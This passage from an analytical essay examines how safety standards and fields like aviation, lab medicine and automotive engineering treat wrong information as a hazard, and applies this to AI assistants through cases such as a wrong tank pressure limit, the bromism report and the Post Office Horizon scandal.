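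The draft also excludes a system that can meet the tolerable risk on its own if the integrity it needs is below SIL 1. For example, if a plant only has to reduce a risk by a factor of five, and an assistant can do this without other protection, the plant does not need to apply IEC 61508 to the assistant. Many advisory tools may fall below SIL 1 because their owners see them as a convenience and claim little or no risk reduction for them.

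The assistant that gave the technician the wrong pressure limit is a different case, because it only supplies a number to the equipment that performs the safety function. The plant would have to catch the error when it reviews setpoint changes, and the standard would require nothing of the assistant's developer.

With a general chatbot on someone's phone, even the equipment under control is missing. Without a particular tank or machine, engineers cannot work out which accidents are possible or how much protection is necessary. A chatbot's developer does not know whether a question about gas pressure concerns an industrial tank or a garden barbecue. A wrong answer still fits the definition of a hazard, but the standard provides no way to derive a requirement from it. A company that gives the chatbot to its staff for work on known equipment could supply the missing information.

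The vehicle standards cover only road vehicles in series production, so their scope depends on which of the vehicle's functions matter for safety. ISO writes that the guidance in ISO/PAS 8800 is relevant wherever "safety requirements can foreseeably be allocated" to the AI. The word "foreseeably" suggests that a carmaker cannot keep an assistant out of scope merely by classifying it as entertainment, because a safety requirement is foreseeable if drivers are likely to ask the assistant about the brakes.

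An assistant may run on a remote server instead of in the car. The ISO document covers interactions with outside AI that can affect the vehicle's safety, but not the development of that AI. A carmaker would then have to plan for wrong answers from the server. The company that trained the language model would have no duties under the document, though it could use the document as a reference.

### The three errors under each standard

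Each of the three errors has a counterpart in a plant covered by IEC 61508. For example, the camera on a driverless forklift could miss a worker, an assistant could misstate the meaning of an alarm lamp on the tank's control panel, or an accurate summary for the next shift could omit that the relief valve is shut off for repair. The table shows when each error would count as a cause of hazard. It does not cover which software technology classes IEC would permit in a safety function.

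| Standard | Missed pedestrian | Misstated warning light | Summary without the decisive fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (plant counterpart) | yes, if the camera is part of a safety function | only if a safety function depends on the answer | only if a safety function depends on the summary |
| ISO 26262 | only if a fault caused the miss | only if a fault caused the answer | only if a fault caused the omission |
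| ISO 21448 | yes, as a functional insufficiency | doubtful, because the assistant has no complex sensors | doubtful, for the same reason |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | yes, as an output insufficiency | yes, once there is a safety requirement for the answer | only if a safety requirement covers the missing fact |

The entries for ISO 26262 exclude errors that occur without a fault, because ISO covers those in ISO 21448. Under a broader reading of "design intent", ISO 26262 would cover more causes of hazard.

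The standards appear to leave the misstated warning light uncovered. ISO 26262 doesn't apply because no fault caused it, and ISO 21448 probably doesn't apply because no complex sensor was involved. ISO/PAS 8800 would cover it as an output insufficiency, but relies on a hazard analysis that engineers have carried out under one of the other two.

ISO 26262 offers a way around this gap because its hazard analysis comes early. Bagschik and colleagues quote its rule that analysts work from what the item does, so that "the detailed design of the item does not necessarily need to be known". Analysts can therefore record "the assistant states the wrong meaning of a brake warning" without asking whether a faulty chip or a language model would cause it. If the danger is serious enough, the analysis produces a safety requirement for correct answers. Once the designers choose a language model, ISO/PAS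 8800 applies to that requirement. This works only if the carmaker includes the assistant in the analysis.

The incomplete summary is the hardest of the three, but not because it is an omission. Putze and colleagues stress that omissions, such as failing to adjust the distance to the vehicle ahead, make up an important share of hazardous behaviors. The missed pedestrian is also an omission. The camera model may have listed every car, sign and cyclist correctly and left out only the pedestrian, in which case every entry in its list was true.

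The pedestrian case is easier because engineers know beforehand that the list must include every person in the car's path. For some documents, they can also specify in advance what must be included. A plant can require every handover summary to name the protective devices that are out of service, and a carmaker can require the assistant to repeat any instruction not to drive. Testers can then check summaries much as they check stop-sign detections. Without such a rule, they would have to judge which fact was decisive for each reader, which may depend on what the reader already knows and is about to do.

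## Fields that already treat wrong information as a hazard

A pilot descending through cloud relies on satellite guidance, a doctor on a blood sugar reading, a reversing driver on a camera image, and an oil platform's crew on a forecast of when a pump will fail. If the information is wrong, someone can die even though no machine has caught fire or broken apart. Engineers in these fields have had to decide what counts as wrong information, who will act on it, how rare it must be, and how to check.

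### A height that is off by 35 meters

Satellite navigation can guide an aircraft down to 200 feet (about 61 meters) above the runway, where the pilot must either see the runway or climb away. Aviation engineers call the guidance "hazardously misleading information" if the position is wrong by more than a fixed limit and the pilot isn't warned in time. For this kind of approach, the EU-U.S. Working Group C ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *Milestone 2 Report* (2015) gives a vertical limit of 35 meters, more than half the remaining height, and requires the warning within six seconds.

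The receiver in the aircraft cannot measure its own error, so it calculates an upper bound on the error from the positions of the satellites and the stated accuracy of their signals. If the bound exceeds 35 meters, the receiver withdraws the vertical guidance. Suppose the bound is 28 meters. A true error of 20 meters is within the bound, so the information is not misleading. An error of 30 meters exceeds the bound and makes the information misleading, but not hazardous, because the error is still below the 35-meter limit. An error of 40 meters exceeds both, which makes the information hazardously misleading unless the pilot gets a warning within six seconds.

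International rules allow misleading guidance in at most two of every 10 million approaches. The target for the same information depends on how it is used. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, assigns a hazard level of one in 10 million to vertical guidance down to 200 feet. For guidance that only steers left and right, the level is one in 100,000, and only sideways errors of about 200 meters or more matter. *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users*, by Pullen, Walter and Enge, argues that cars and ships, which can use the same corrected signals, do not need such conservative protection.

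The rules also limit whose errors count. The Philippine regulator's version, CAAP (2023), applies the requirement to the satellite signals and assumes that the receiver never fails, so that a satellite operator is not responsible for a broken receiver.

Nobody can verify such a target by counting events alone, because testers would need about 15 million approaches without one to be 95% confident that the rate is below two in 10 million. Engineers instead list the possible faults and show that monitors catch them. According to the FAA, most GPS faults have come from satellite clocks that drift out of control and from bad data that ground staff upload. If engineers change one of the monitors in the American ground network that corrects GPS, they must repeat the full analysis of hazardously misleading information for that monitor.

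They can also compare the stated accuracy with measured errors. The FAA did this for GPS signals from 2008 and 2009 and found that a proposed new method of checking satellites would have protected pilots adequately throughout.

That method can miss an error that affects every satellite, however. The receiver compares each satellite with the consensus of the others, which exposes a single bad one. But if the data on the Earth's orientation are wrong, the whole constellation shifts together and the satellites still agree. The tank's reviewers would have the same problem if they checked the technician's figure by asking the same assistant.

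Cockpit displays show why wrong information can be worse than none. In cloud, pilots depend on a display of the aircraft's attitude, meaning how far it is pitching and banking. FAA guidance on these displays leads to roughly the following targets:

| Failure | Usual class | Maximum rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Both main displays go blank, but the standby instrument works | major to hazardous | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million |
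| One main display is misleading | hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Both main displays are misleading | catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion |

Pilots know they must use the standby instrument when their screens go blank, but they have much less reason to look at that instrument when both screens show the same wrong horizon.

### A laboratory result and the doctor who believes it

Medical device makers disagree about whether wrong information is itself a hazard under ISO 14971. For laboratory tests, ISO settled the matter in its 2020 guidance on the standard, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023) reprints unchanged. A test result is a hazard if it could lead to harmful treatment or to the patient not getting needed treatment. A numerical result is incorrect if it differs from the correct value by more than its medical use allows.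 A late result can also be a hazard, as can a correct result reported with wrong or missing information, such as the patient's age or the unit of measurement. This guidance therefore already has a category for omissions like the one in the recall summary.

Device makers often claim accuracy for only 95% of results, so a device that works as designed will still give some patients an inaccurate result. ISO counts that result as a hazard even though nothing malfunctioned, which avoids the argument about "design intent" that can arise under ISO 26262.

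The guidance sets out the path to harm for a test in a hospital laboratory:

1. A device fails or someone makes a mistake in using it.
2. The device produces an incorrect result, which is the hazard.
3. The laboratory does not notice.
4. The laboratory reports the result to the doctor, which creates the hazardous situation.
5. The doctor does not recognize the error.
6. The doctor makes a wrong diagnosis.
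7. The doctor gives the wrong treatment or withholds the right one.
8. The patient is injured, which is the harm.

ISO places the hazardous situation at step 4 because the device maker has little influence on what happens afterwards. This also splits the probability of harm into two factors that are multiplied together. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. People who know the device and the laboratory estimate P1, and people who know how doctors use the result estimate P2.

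Suppose a falsely high blood sugar reading reaches a doctor once in 100,000 tests, and one such reading in 50 leads to a serious injury. The probability of serious injury per test is then 1/100,000 × 1/50, or one in 5 million. EFLM, the European federation for laboratory medicine, points out that falsely low readings have different consequences, so they need their own estimate.

P2 depends heavily on whether the error looks plausible. A doctor will probably question a reading that no living patient could have, but may well act on one that is moderately wrong. Similarly, the tank technician would reject a pressure limit of 2,500 bar but might accept 25 bar, which is the real limit of another tank. To estimate P2, analysts ask whether a competent doctor would notice the error, whether normal practice requires a second test, and whether the doctor would decide mainly on this result. Experiments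 on how people rely on AI could help answer the same questions for an assistant.

If analysts can estimate only one of the two probabilities, the guidance allows them to set the other to 1. For example, a plant that does not know how often its staff catch a wrong pressure limit would assume they never do. If analysts cannot estimate the probability of harm at all, they must judge the risk by severity alone and concentrate on preventing the hazardous situation. This may be too pessimistic, but it allows analysis without good data.

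The doctor in the chain lowers P2, but a manufacturer can't assume by how much. In an article on decision support systems, Johner Institute criticizes makers who argue that a doctor will check the output anyway, and insists they prove that doctors reduce the probability of harm. Responsibility also shifts along the chain. ISO's risk standard for laboratories, *Medical laboratories* (2026), excludes risks from decisions that doctors make after they receive a result. The device maker includes those decisions in its analysis but aims its safety measures mainly at P1, which it can control.

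Patients who test their own blood sugar have no laboratory or doctor to catch a wrong reading. ISO's example identifies the patient's wrong decision to take a drug as the hazardous situation, and covers the whole chain of events in one calculation. The technician using an AI assistant is more like this patient than like the hospital doctor.

Makers can verify a test's accuracy before sale by running samples with known values. Verifying accuracy is harder once the device is in use. ISO notes that laboratories generally can't tell a reported result was wrong unless a doctor complains, so makers find it easier to track faults in their devices than the injuries that follow.

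### Machine learning devices and hospital software

AAMI, an American standards body for medical technology, and the British Standards Institution jointly published TIR34971, a guide that builds on this process for medical devices that use machine learning (AAMI, 2023). The US Food and Drug Administration had already recognized the 2022 report on which the guide is based. According to AAMI's *Application of ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), the guide covers risks including those from data management, training and bias, and gives tables of hazards, the harms they could lead to and possible safety measures.

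In June 2026, ISO published an international successor, ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2026), which does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. ISO's August 2025 draft, *Medical devices*, covered machine learning devices without exception. ISO added the exclusion in a second draft, which went to a vote in February 2026.

The scope clause gives no reason, but the way the guidance works suggests one. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review from a testing and certification company, describes the guidance as fitting models with a limited range of outputs, limited variation in inputs, and a correct answer that makers can define and test against. A model that labels a skin lesion as benign or malignant fits well, but a chatbot that discusses whatever a patient asks about does not.

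NSF finds the boundary hard to draw because language models are also machine learning models, and a maker can use one to choose between two labels. It also notes that the guidance names problems such as "overtrust" and poor data but rarely explains how to measure them or how much is acceptable.

England has a broader standard, DCB0129, that covers hospital IT systems such as patient records. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards* explains that the Health and Social Care Act 2012 requires manufacturers to meet it. If a manufacturer plans to put a medical device into such a system, the NHS requires compliance with both DCB0129 and ISO 14971. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists the main duties, which include running a risk management process in proportion to the system and naming a clinical safety officer.

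The central document is the hazard log. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires it to cover each hazard from discovery through risk evaluation and safety measures to later monitoring. Suppose a records system sometimes shows the previous patient's allergies when a doctor opens the next patient's file. The log would list an allergic reaction as the possible harm, with a rating for its severity and likelihood. It would also describe the safety measure, perhaps clearing the screen until the new file has loaded, with test evidence and a rating for the remaining risk.

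This example requires neither a faulty component nor a physical connection between the software and the patient. But the log has no equivalent of aviation's two in 10 million, and it only helps with hazards that somebody has thought of. *Assess and mitigate risk*, a guide from Scotland's Right Decision Service, therefore tells makers of decision support tools to examine each function for ways it could fail and to keep updating the log after launch.

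England's standard may soon deal with AI more directly. SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, reports that the NHS is reviewing the standard to reflect advances including AI. The consultation closed on September 11, 2026.

### A frozen rear-view image

An accurate image from a car's rear camera can become dangerous if the screen freezes. A driver backing out of a garage may be looking at an image from three seconds ago, when the driveway was empty, although a child has since walked behind the car.

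Car suppliers commonly design rear-view camera systems and dashboard warning lights to ASIL B, although each carmaker has to derive the level for its own vehicle. For the frozen image, engineers might choose S3 for severity because the child could die, E3 for exposure because drivers reverse fairly often, and C2 for controllability because many drivers also check their mirrors. In the ISO 26262 table, this combination gives ASIL B. If the screen went black, nearly all drivers would notice and look around, which might justify C1 and lower the result to ASIL A. The frozen image would then have a stricter target than the black screen because it looks plausible, as in the cockpit.

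To guard against a frozen picture, the camera commonly numbers each frame. A monitor separate from the display software checks that the numbers keep changing and blanks the screen if they stop. The monitor has to react quickly because a car reversing at 5 km/h travels about 1.4 meters every second. Testers can freeze the picture on purpose and measure how long the system takes to react.

A missing warning light is dangerous only if something else is already wrong, such as a brake fluid leak. Engineers know exactly what the warning symbol should look like, so a monitor can compare the image sent to the screen with a stored pattern.

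These monitors check whether the information arrives, but not whether the driver understands it. A carmaker could spend heavily to make the brake warning light reliable, then lose that protection if an assistant tells the driver the light is a service reminder.

### Advice on an oil platform

Offshore oil and gas operators have less help from standards with this problem. Norway's safety regulator for the industry asked DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, to review the risks of AI. In the resulting report, *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence in the petroleum sector*, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) count advisory, planning and condition-monitoring systems as safety-related, alongside control systems and automatic shutdowns. They do so because wrong information from AI can lead people to make wrong operational decisions,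 which can lead to an accident. IEC 61508 uses "safety-related" more narrowly, only for systems that have to carry out a safety function.

One of their examples is an AI tool that analyzes equipment data and gives operators an argument for testing safety equipment less often. Dangerous faults may then stay hidden for longer, making the equipment less dependable even though the AI never acts on it directly. For a simple shutdown, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly proportional to the time between tests. If it is one in 150 with yearly tests, it rises to about one in 75 with tests every two years, and the function drops from the SIL 2 range to SIL 1.

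Markussen and colleagues find few established standards for advisory and planning systems, so these systems have no equivalent of the aviation target or an ASIL. They expect AI to spread quickly in advisory tools, while strict requirements keep it out of dedicated safety systems for now. AI is therefore likely to be used first in the systems with the weakest rules.

Norwegian regulation relies instead on barriers, which are measures that prevent an accident or limit its consequences. Engineers assume that any system will sometimes fail, and ask whether something independent of it will stop the failure from becoming an accident. For an AI tool, they would have to show that someone or something can detect the unsafe condition without depending on the tool.

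Wrong AI output can be difficult to recognize, because the software may raise no alarm in a situation that its training did not cover. An operator can compare the AI's result with one from a different method, such as a conventional simulation, or watch the process measurements. These checks take time and a deep understanding of the process. Markussen and colleagues consider that understanding more important in most cases than knowing how AI works. Even an expert may miss a small deviation.

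A barrier can easily lose its independence. In the gas tank example, the shutdown's pressure sensor works independently of the AI assistant, but the limit that the technician entered depends on the assistant.

### What a general-purpose assistant lacks

The precedents become more precise as the information and its use become better defined:

| Information | What counts as wrong | Who acts on it | Target | How engineers check | Warning |
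|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite guidance | error above 35 meters | pilot on approach | two in 10 million approaches | fault analysis and measured errors | alert within six seconds |
| Laboratory result | error above the medical limit, or a late result | doctor treating a patient | acceptable risk, from P1 × P2 and severity | samples with known values | error message or withheld result |
| Rear-view image | picture that no longer changes | driver reversing | commonly ASIL B | deliberately frozen frames | blank screen |
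| Offshore advice | differs for each tool | operators and planners | no general target | independent methods or measurements | often none |

The best-developed cases all have a defined quantity, a known user, a known task, a truth that engineers can check, and a way to warn the user. A general-purpose assistant almost completely lacks the first three and only partly has the last two.

A chatbot has no single quantity for which engineers could set a limit, and its developer cannot list all the questions it might be asked or all its possible answers. A laboratory analyzer may run dozens of different tests, but its maker can list them all, along with their possible results, and set an error limit for each test. This is possible even when the results are not numbers, as with an HIV test, which only has to come out positive, negative or indeterminate.

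The developer also doesn't know the user or the task, because they can't tell a question about an industrial tank from one about a garden barbecue. They could apply the strictest target to every answer, which would be very expensive, or have the assistant ask what the answer is for, which works only if people reply accurately.

An answer can often be checked against a known truth, such as the tank's limit, which is stamped on its plate. It is harder to judge untested answers from tested ones. A laboratory device that performs well on known samples will probably perform well on similar blood from new patients. But the next question someone asks an assistant may have little in common with those in any test, so a good average score is weaker evidence that the answer will be right.

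Warnings are perhaps the most promising of the five. An assistant can decline to answer or say it is unsure, much as a test can come back indeterminate, and developers can measure how often its stated confidence is justified. Experience with cockpit displays and rear-view cameras suggests such warnings are worthwhile, because people handle missing information better than convincing errors. But if the same model produces the answer and estimates how reliable it is, one mistake can corrupt both. A second model may not help much if it was trained on the same documents.

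A plant could meet all five conditions shared by the precedents if it narrowed the assistant's job. It could let only its own technicians use the assistant, restrict it to questions about pressure limits, and have separate software check every answer against the official equipment register and block any that differ. However, safety would then depend on the register, and the plant might do better to show technicians the register's figure directly.

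## Causal chains that pass through a person's decision

A wrong altitude reading or blood test result hurts someone only after a pilot or doctor acts on it, but engineers in those fields still treat the wrong information as a cause of the accident. The same reasoning applies to AI output if the output changes what someone believes, the belief changes what they do, the action leads to harm, and engineers can name each of these links before anyone uses the system. A misleading answer would then belong in a causal analysis next to stuck valves and broken sensors.

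### From an answer to an explosion

The assistant's answer of 25 bar matters only if the technician believes it. Nobody can observe a belief, so a claim that the answer caused the belief may look like guesswork. The technician may have thought the limit was 25 bar before he asked, in which case the answer changed nothing.

Engineers can test this link by having one group of technicians set a shutdown with the assistant's help and another group set it from the tank's documents. If the first group enters 25 bar far more often, the assistant's answer caused the difference. The experiment wouldn't show how one particular technician reached a decision, but a hazard analysis doesn't require that. People in a HAZOP workshop can record that an outlet valve could close by mistake without proving that it ever has.

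A deeper objection to the link from belief to action is that the technician, unlike a valve, had a choice about entering 25 bar. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a later person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the causal connection between an earlier act and the harm. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. Britain's highest court took a similar view, ruling that the supplier had not caused the death because the other man had freely chosen to inject.

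However, the man with the syringe knew that it contained heroin. The technician didn't know that 25 bar was the limit of a different tank, so his decision was free but not informed. A person's decision breaks the causal chain when it is both, and misleading output keeps it from being informed.

This reply doesn't cover every case. Suppose the assistant says it is unsure, the technician reads "10 bar" on the plate, and he enters 25 anyway because a higher setting means fewer shutdowns. He now knows roughly what he is risking, and most of the blame is his. The plant's managers would still want to prevent the explosion, and ISO 21448 already counts foreseeable misuse as a cause of hazard. Prevention only requires that people react predictably enough for engineers to plan around them, as traffic engineers do when they rely on drivers choosing to stop at red lights.

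The wrong setting can still count as a cause of the explosion, though it is remote from the harm. Nothing bursts until an outlet valve closes and the relief valve fails, which may take years. Most faults that engineers analyze are similarly remote, since a well-protected plant has an accident only when several things go wrong together. On Lundteigen's figures, the wrong setting makes an explosion 100 times as frequent. The technician's poor schooling may be a cause too, but the plant can't change it, and analysts can reasonably stop at causes that somebody who designs or runs the system can do something about.

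The hardest objection is that an explosion is easy to trace back to the assistant afterwards but hard to foresee, because the technician might ask about anything. Analysts can get around this by working backwards from the harm. The tank bursts if the pressure rises and the shutdown doesn't act in time. The shutdown won't act in time if its setting is too high, which happens if someone entered a wrong number. That number could have come from a misprinted manual, a colleague's memory or an AI assistant. The plant has a limited number of tanks and settings, so the work is manageable, and nobody has to list every question the technician might ask.

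The objection is only partly answered for a general chatbot, because its developer has no equipment to work backwards from. The developer can name only broad kinds of causal chain, such as those that start with a wrong dose or a poisonous plant described as edible.

### An oracle in the causal chain

Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, reaches a similar position through a more technical argument in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*. He starts from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that describes AI as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that uses that knowledge. Ladkin calls such a model an oracle for its subject because the rest of the system queries it and uses the answers.

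IEC 61508 already requires engineers to trace each hazard back to the subsystems that could contribute to it. An oracle's answers may be part of that causal chain. Engineers therefore need to know which questions the system will put to the oracle, and whether they can make a case that it answers those questions accurately. Ladkin thinks nothing more is required if AI works as the technical report describes.

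A neural network that steers an aircraft has to be accurate on every input within its operating range, but an oracle has to be accurate only on the questions it actually gets, so it takes less work to check. If a plant has 40 tanks and uses an assistant only to look up their pressure limits, engineers have to check 40 answers, plus the different ways of asking for each.

Ladkin proposes several tests for an oracle. Its subject is precise if questions about it have definite answers, and vague otherwise. A tank's pressure limit is a precise subject, while whether a medical scan looks normal is a vague one. The oracle is accurate to the extent that its answers match the real ones. It is traceable to the extent that it can produce, on request, reasoning that shows its answers are correct or justified.

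An oracle can be accurate even when its subject is vague. Ladkin gives the example of a neural network that classifies magnetic resonance scans as normal or anomalous. Doctors can judge its accuracy by expert opinion and patient outcomes. The network could also be traceable if it listed the body parts it had identified and marked the areas of concern, because a doctor could then check both.

The tank assistant fails the accuracy test, but traceability might still have saved the technician. If the assistant had shown him the register entry it used, he could have seen that the model number belonged to another tank. A fluent explanation would not have been as good, because Ladkin's definition requires the reasoning to come from the computation that produced the answer, and a language model can write plausible reasons for a number it got in some other way.

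In the systems Ladkin has in mind, software receives the answer and uses it in a fixed way, whereas a person may misunderstand even an accurate answer. Suppose the assistant correctly gives a limit of 10 bar in absolute pressure, which includes the roughly 1 bar of the surrounding air. If the technician enters 10 into a controller that measures pressure above that of the surrounding air, the shutdown will trigger about 1 bar above the limit. The recall summary that left out the instruction not to drive would also pass a sentence-by-sentence accuracy check. To catch such errors, engineers have to analyze the person as well as the oracle.

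### A wrong picture of the process

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis that includes the person from the start. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it from Leveson's view that accidents come from inadequate control, which can occur even when every part works. In STPA, a controller is a person, an algorithm or an organization that acts on a process and gets feedback from it. Every controller has a model of that process, called a process model, or a mental model if the controller is human. If the model is wrong, the controller can do something dangerous even though it hasn't malfunctioned.

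In STPA terms, the technician is a controller whose mental model is wrong, because the technician wrongly believes the tank can withstand 25 bar. Analysts look for wrong mental models as routinely as faulty sensors. They don't have to decide whether a wrong answer is a malfunction, which is hard to settle under ISO 26262.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems. One is an advisory system under development in the Netherlands that predicts late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies before doctors suspect it. It uses linear regression, a simple statistical method. The system raises an alarm, and a doctor decides what to do.

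The analysis begins with losses, meaning anything the people involved value and could lose. Rismani and colleagues list four: death or injury of a baby, wasted time, damage to the doctor's reputation, and loss of patients' privacy. Only the first is harm under IEC 61508. The analysts then mark off the parts of the system that somebody can control, and identify hazards within each. One hazard is that the model's output doesn't meet its performance requirements.

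In the second step, analysts draw a diagram of who controls what, with arrows pointing down for control actions and up for feedback. The doctor controls the baby's treatment, and test results come back as feedback. The alarm's place in the diagram depends on the hospital's rules. It supports doctors' decisions if they are free to ignore it, but if the hospital makes its use mandatory, Rismani and colleagues treat the alarm system as a controller in its own right because it constrains what doctors decide. Calling a tool "advisory" therefore doesn't determine how much control it has.

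In the third step, analysts look for control actions that would be unsafe. STPA has four standard ways for this to happen. For the sepsis alarm, they might be:

| How a control action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't provide it | A baby is developing sepsis and no alarm sounds |
| The controller provides it when it is dangerous | An alarm for a healthy baby leads to unnecessary antibiotics |
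| It comes too early or too late | The alarm sounds when the baby is already visibly ill |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The alarm clears before the doctor gets back to the ward |

The last step is to work out why each of these might happen. In one scenario from the study, the doctor doesn't understand the reason for the alarm, so they order the wrong laboratory test or make the wrong diagnosis. Rismani and colleagues also describe a kind of scenario they consider specific to AI, in which developers retrain or extend a system and its safeguards don't keep up. A doctor who has learned when to trust the alarm might then be relying on experience with an older version.

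Analysts turn each scenario into a safety requirement. For example, they might require the alarm to display the measurements that triggered it and the hospital to inform doctors before it installs a retrained model, both of which testers can verify.

The sepsis case shows that analysts can apply a recognized hazard analysis method to an advisory system and account for people's wrong beliefs. It is weaker evidence that the analysis is complete, because one researcher did most of the work, using a published paper on the project and a preliminary meeting with its developers. Other analysts might have found different hazards. STPA also produces no probabilities, so engineers can't derive a SIL from it alone.

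General-purpose tools were harder to analyze. For one of the other two systems, a text-to-image platform, Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague to determine which hazards anyone could control, so they analyzed one specific use, making storyboards for videos.

### Sodium bromide in place of table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. Within a day he became more paranoid, saw and heard things that weren't there, and tried to escape, so the hospital held him against his will. The cause was bromide, which measured 1,700 milligrams per liter in his blood, when the normal range ends at 7.3. He recovered over three weeks in the hospital.

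The man had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him. He noticed that everything he could find was about eating less sodium, and decided to cut out the chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

The evidence that taking bromide caused his symptoms is very strong. Doctors have known about bromide poisoning for more than a century, and his symptoms faded as the bromide left his body.

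The earlier links are much less certain because the doctors never saw the conversation. According to the report, the man had read there that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". When Eichenberger and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide. The chatbot noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. This shows that the chatbot could produce such an answer, but not what the man read.

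Retellings have made the case sound clearer than it is. Live Science's *Man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting out table salt ended up hospitalized* states as fact that the chatbot suggested replacing sodium chloride with sodium bromide and that the man tried it.

It is also hard to say what would have happened without the chatbot. The man had studied nutrition in college and had already planned an experiment on himself. He might have found bromide in a chemistry book, or found nothing that looked like a substitute and given up.

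These doubts would matter a great deal in a lawsuit but less in a hazard analysis, because analysts only have to decide whether the path is plausible enough to guard against. In this path, a person asks a chatbot to suggest a replacement for something they eat, the chatbot names an industrial substitute, and the person eats it. A developer could have described this path in advance without thinking of bromide and tested a safeguard against it, such as having the chatbot ask what the substitute is for.

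Ladkin's test of accuracy would not necessarily have caught the problem. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, and doctors once recommended it in place of table salt. *Bromide of Sodium*, a medical note of 1871, reports a New York doctor's view that sodium bromide tasted very like common salt and that epilepsy patients could have it mixed into their food instead. His usual dose was 20 grains, or about 1.3 grams, three times a day. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong depends on the purpose of the man's question, which his doctors never knew and the chatbot may not have known either.

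According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, an OpenAI spokesperson responded by pointing to the company's terms, under which the service is not intended for diagnosing or treating health conditions and users shouldn't rely on its output as a sole source. But the man was choosing what to put on his food, not treating a condition, and people can be expected to ask a chatbot about such choices.

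### Shortfalls in the Post Office's accounts

Software without AI can also produce misleading output. From 1999, Britain's Post Office ran its branches on an accounting system called Horizon. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally demanded the money from the person who ran it. It also prosecuted many of these people itself for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon.

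Some of the shortfalls never existed. In one fault, the screen froze while a branch was confirming a delivery of cash, and the system recorded the delivery again each time someone pressed "enter". At a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, it recorded an £8,000 delivery four times, so its records showed £24,000 more than the branch had received. In 2019, the High Court in London found that errors in Horizon had created false shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

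The causal chain is much better documented than in the bromide case. Horizon displayed a shortfall, investigators and jurors believed the money was missing, they prosecuted and convicted the branch operator, and the operator lost their savings or went to prison. The figure mostly harmed people other than those who believed it. Many operators knew they had taken nothing and said so.

Auditors, investigators, prosecutors, judges and juries could have stopped the error. In a calculation like the one for the tank, five independent checks that each miss one error in 10 would together miss one in 100,000. But these checks were not independent, because they all relied on figures from the same system. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The operators could not easily supply that evidence, because they needed the Post Office's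 cooperation to find out what had caused a shortfall.

In 2021, the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly and to disclose what it knew about the system's problems. Under Hart and Honoré's distinction, a juror who had never heard of the errors did not make an informed decision, so the false figure remains a cause of the verdict. An official who knew of the errors and let a prosecution go ahead is a separate and more blameworthy cause. The Post Office could have prevented the convictions by being honest about the software, even without fixing any of its errors.

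An STPA analyst could have found the dangerous path before 1999, because it was obvious that an accounting system might show a false shortfall and that the operator would have to pay. STPA is also designed to find gaps like the missing feedback from operators to the Post Office. IEC 61508 would still not have applied, because Horizon had no safety function. The deaths and illnesses count as harm under the standard, but a safety engineer looking at accounting software in 1999 would hardly have thought of them.

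### Where courts draw the line

Courts have long had to decide who pays when someone follows wrong information. In 2016, an Austrian newspaper mistakenly advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction.

She sued the publisher, and Austria's supreme court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the newspaper was a defective product. A manufacturer has to pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was not careless. The court's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) held that the newspaper was not defective, because the advice was a service, the paper was only the medium, and the error did not concern how to use the newspaper.

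The Court of Justice of the European Union based its ruling in *Krone* on what a product is, not on whether the reader's decision had broken the causal chain. It left open whether she could claim on other grounds, such as the publisher's carelessness. *Krone* is therefore not a precedent for the view that a reader who follows advice is solely responsible for the result. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a commentary in the *European Review of Private Law*, agrees with the result but not with all of the arguments.

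American courts have taken a different approach. In 1964, an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas, killing all 29 people on board. The approach chart showed the route in two drawings, one from above and one from the side. The drawings seemed to have the same scale, but their scales differed by a factor of five. Every word and number on the chart was correct. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeals court still upheld a finding that the chart was a defective product, because pilots use such a chart to take in the situation at a glance and the drawings misled them.

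In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court went further and held a chart publisher liable for a crash in Alaska, even though the chart accurately reproduced a faulty government approach procedure. By analogy, the developer of an assistant might not escape liability by showing that the error was already in a document the assistant used.

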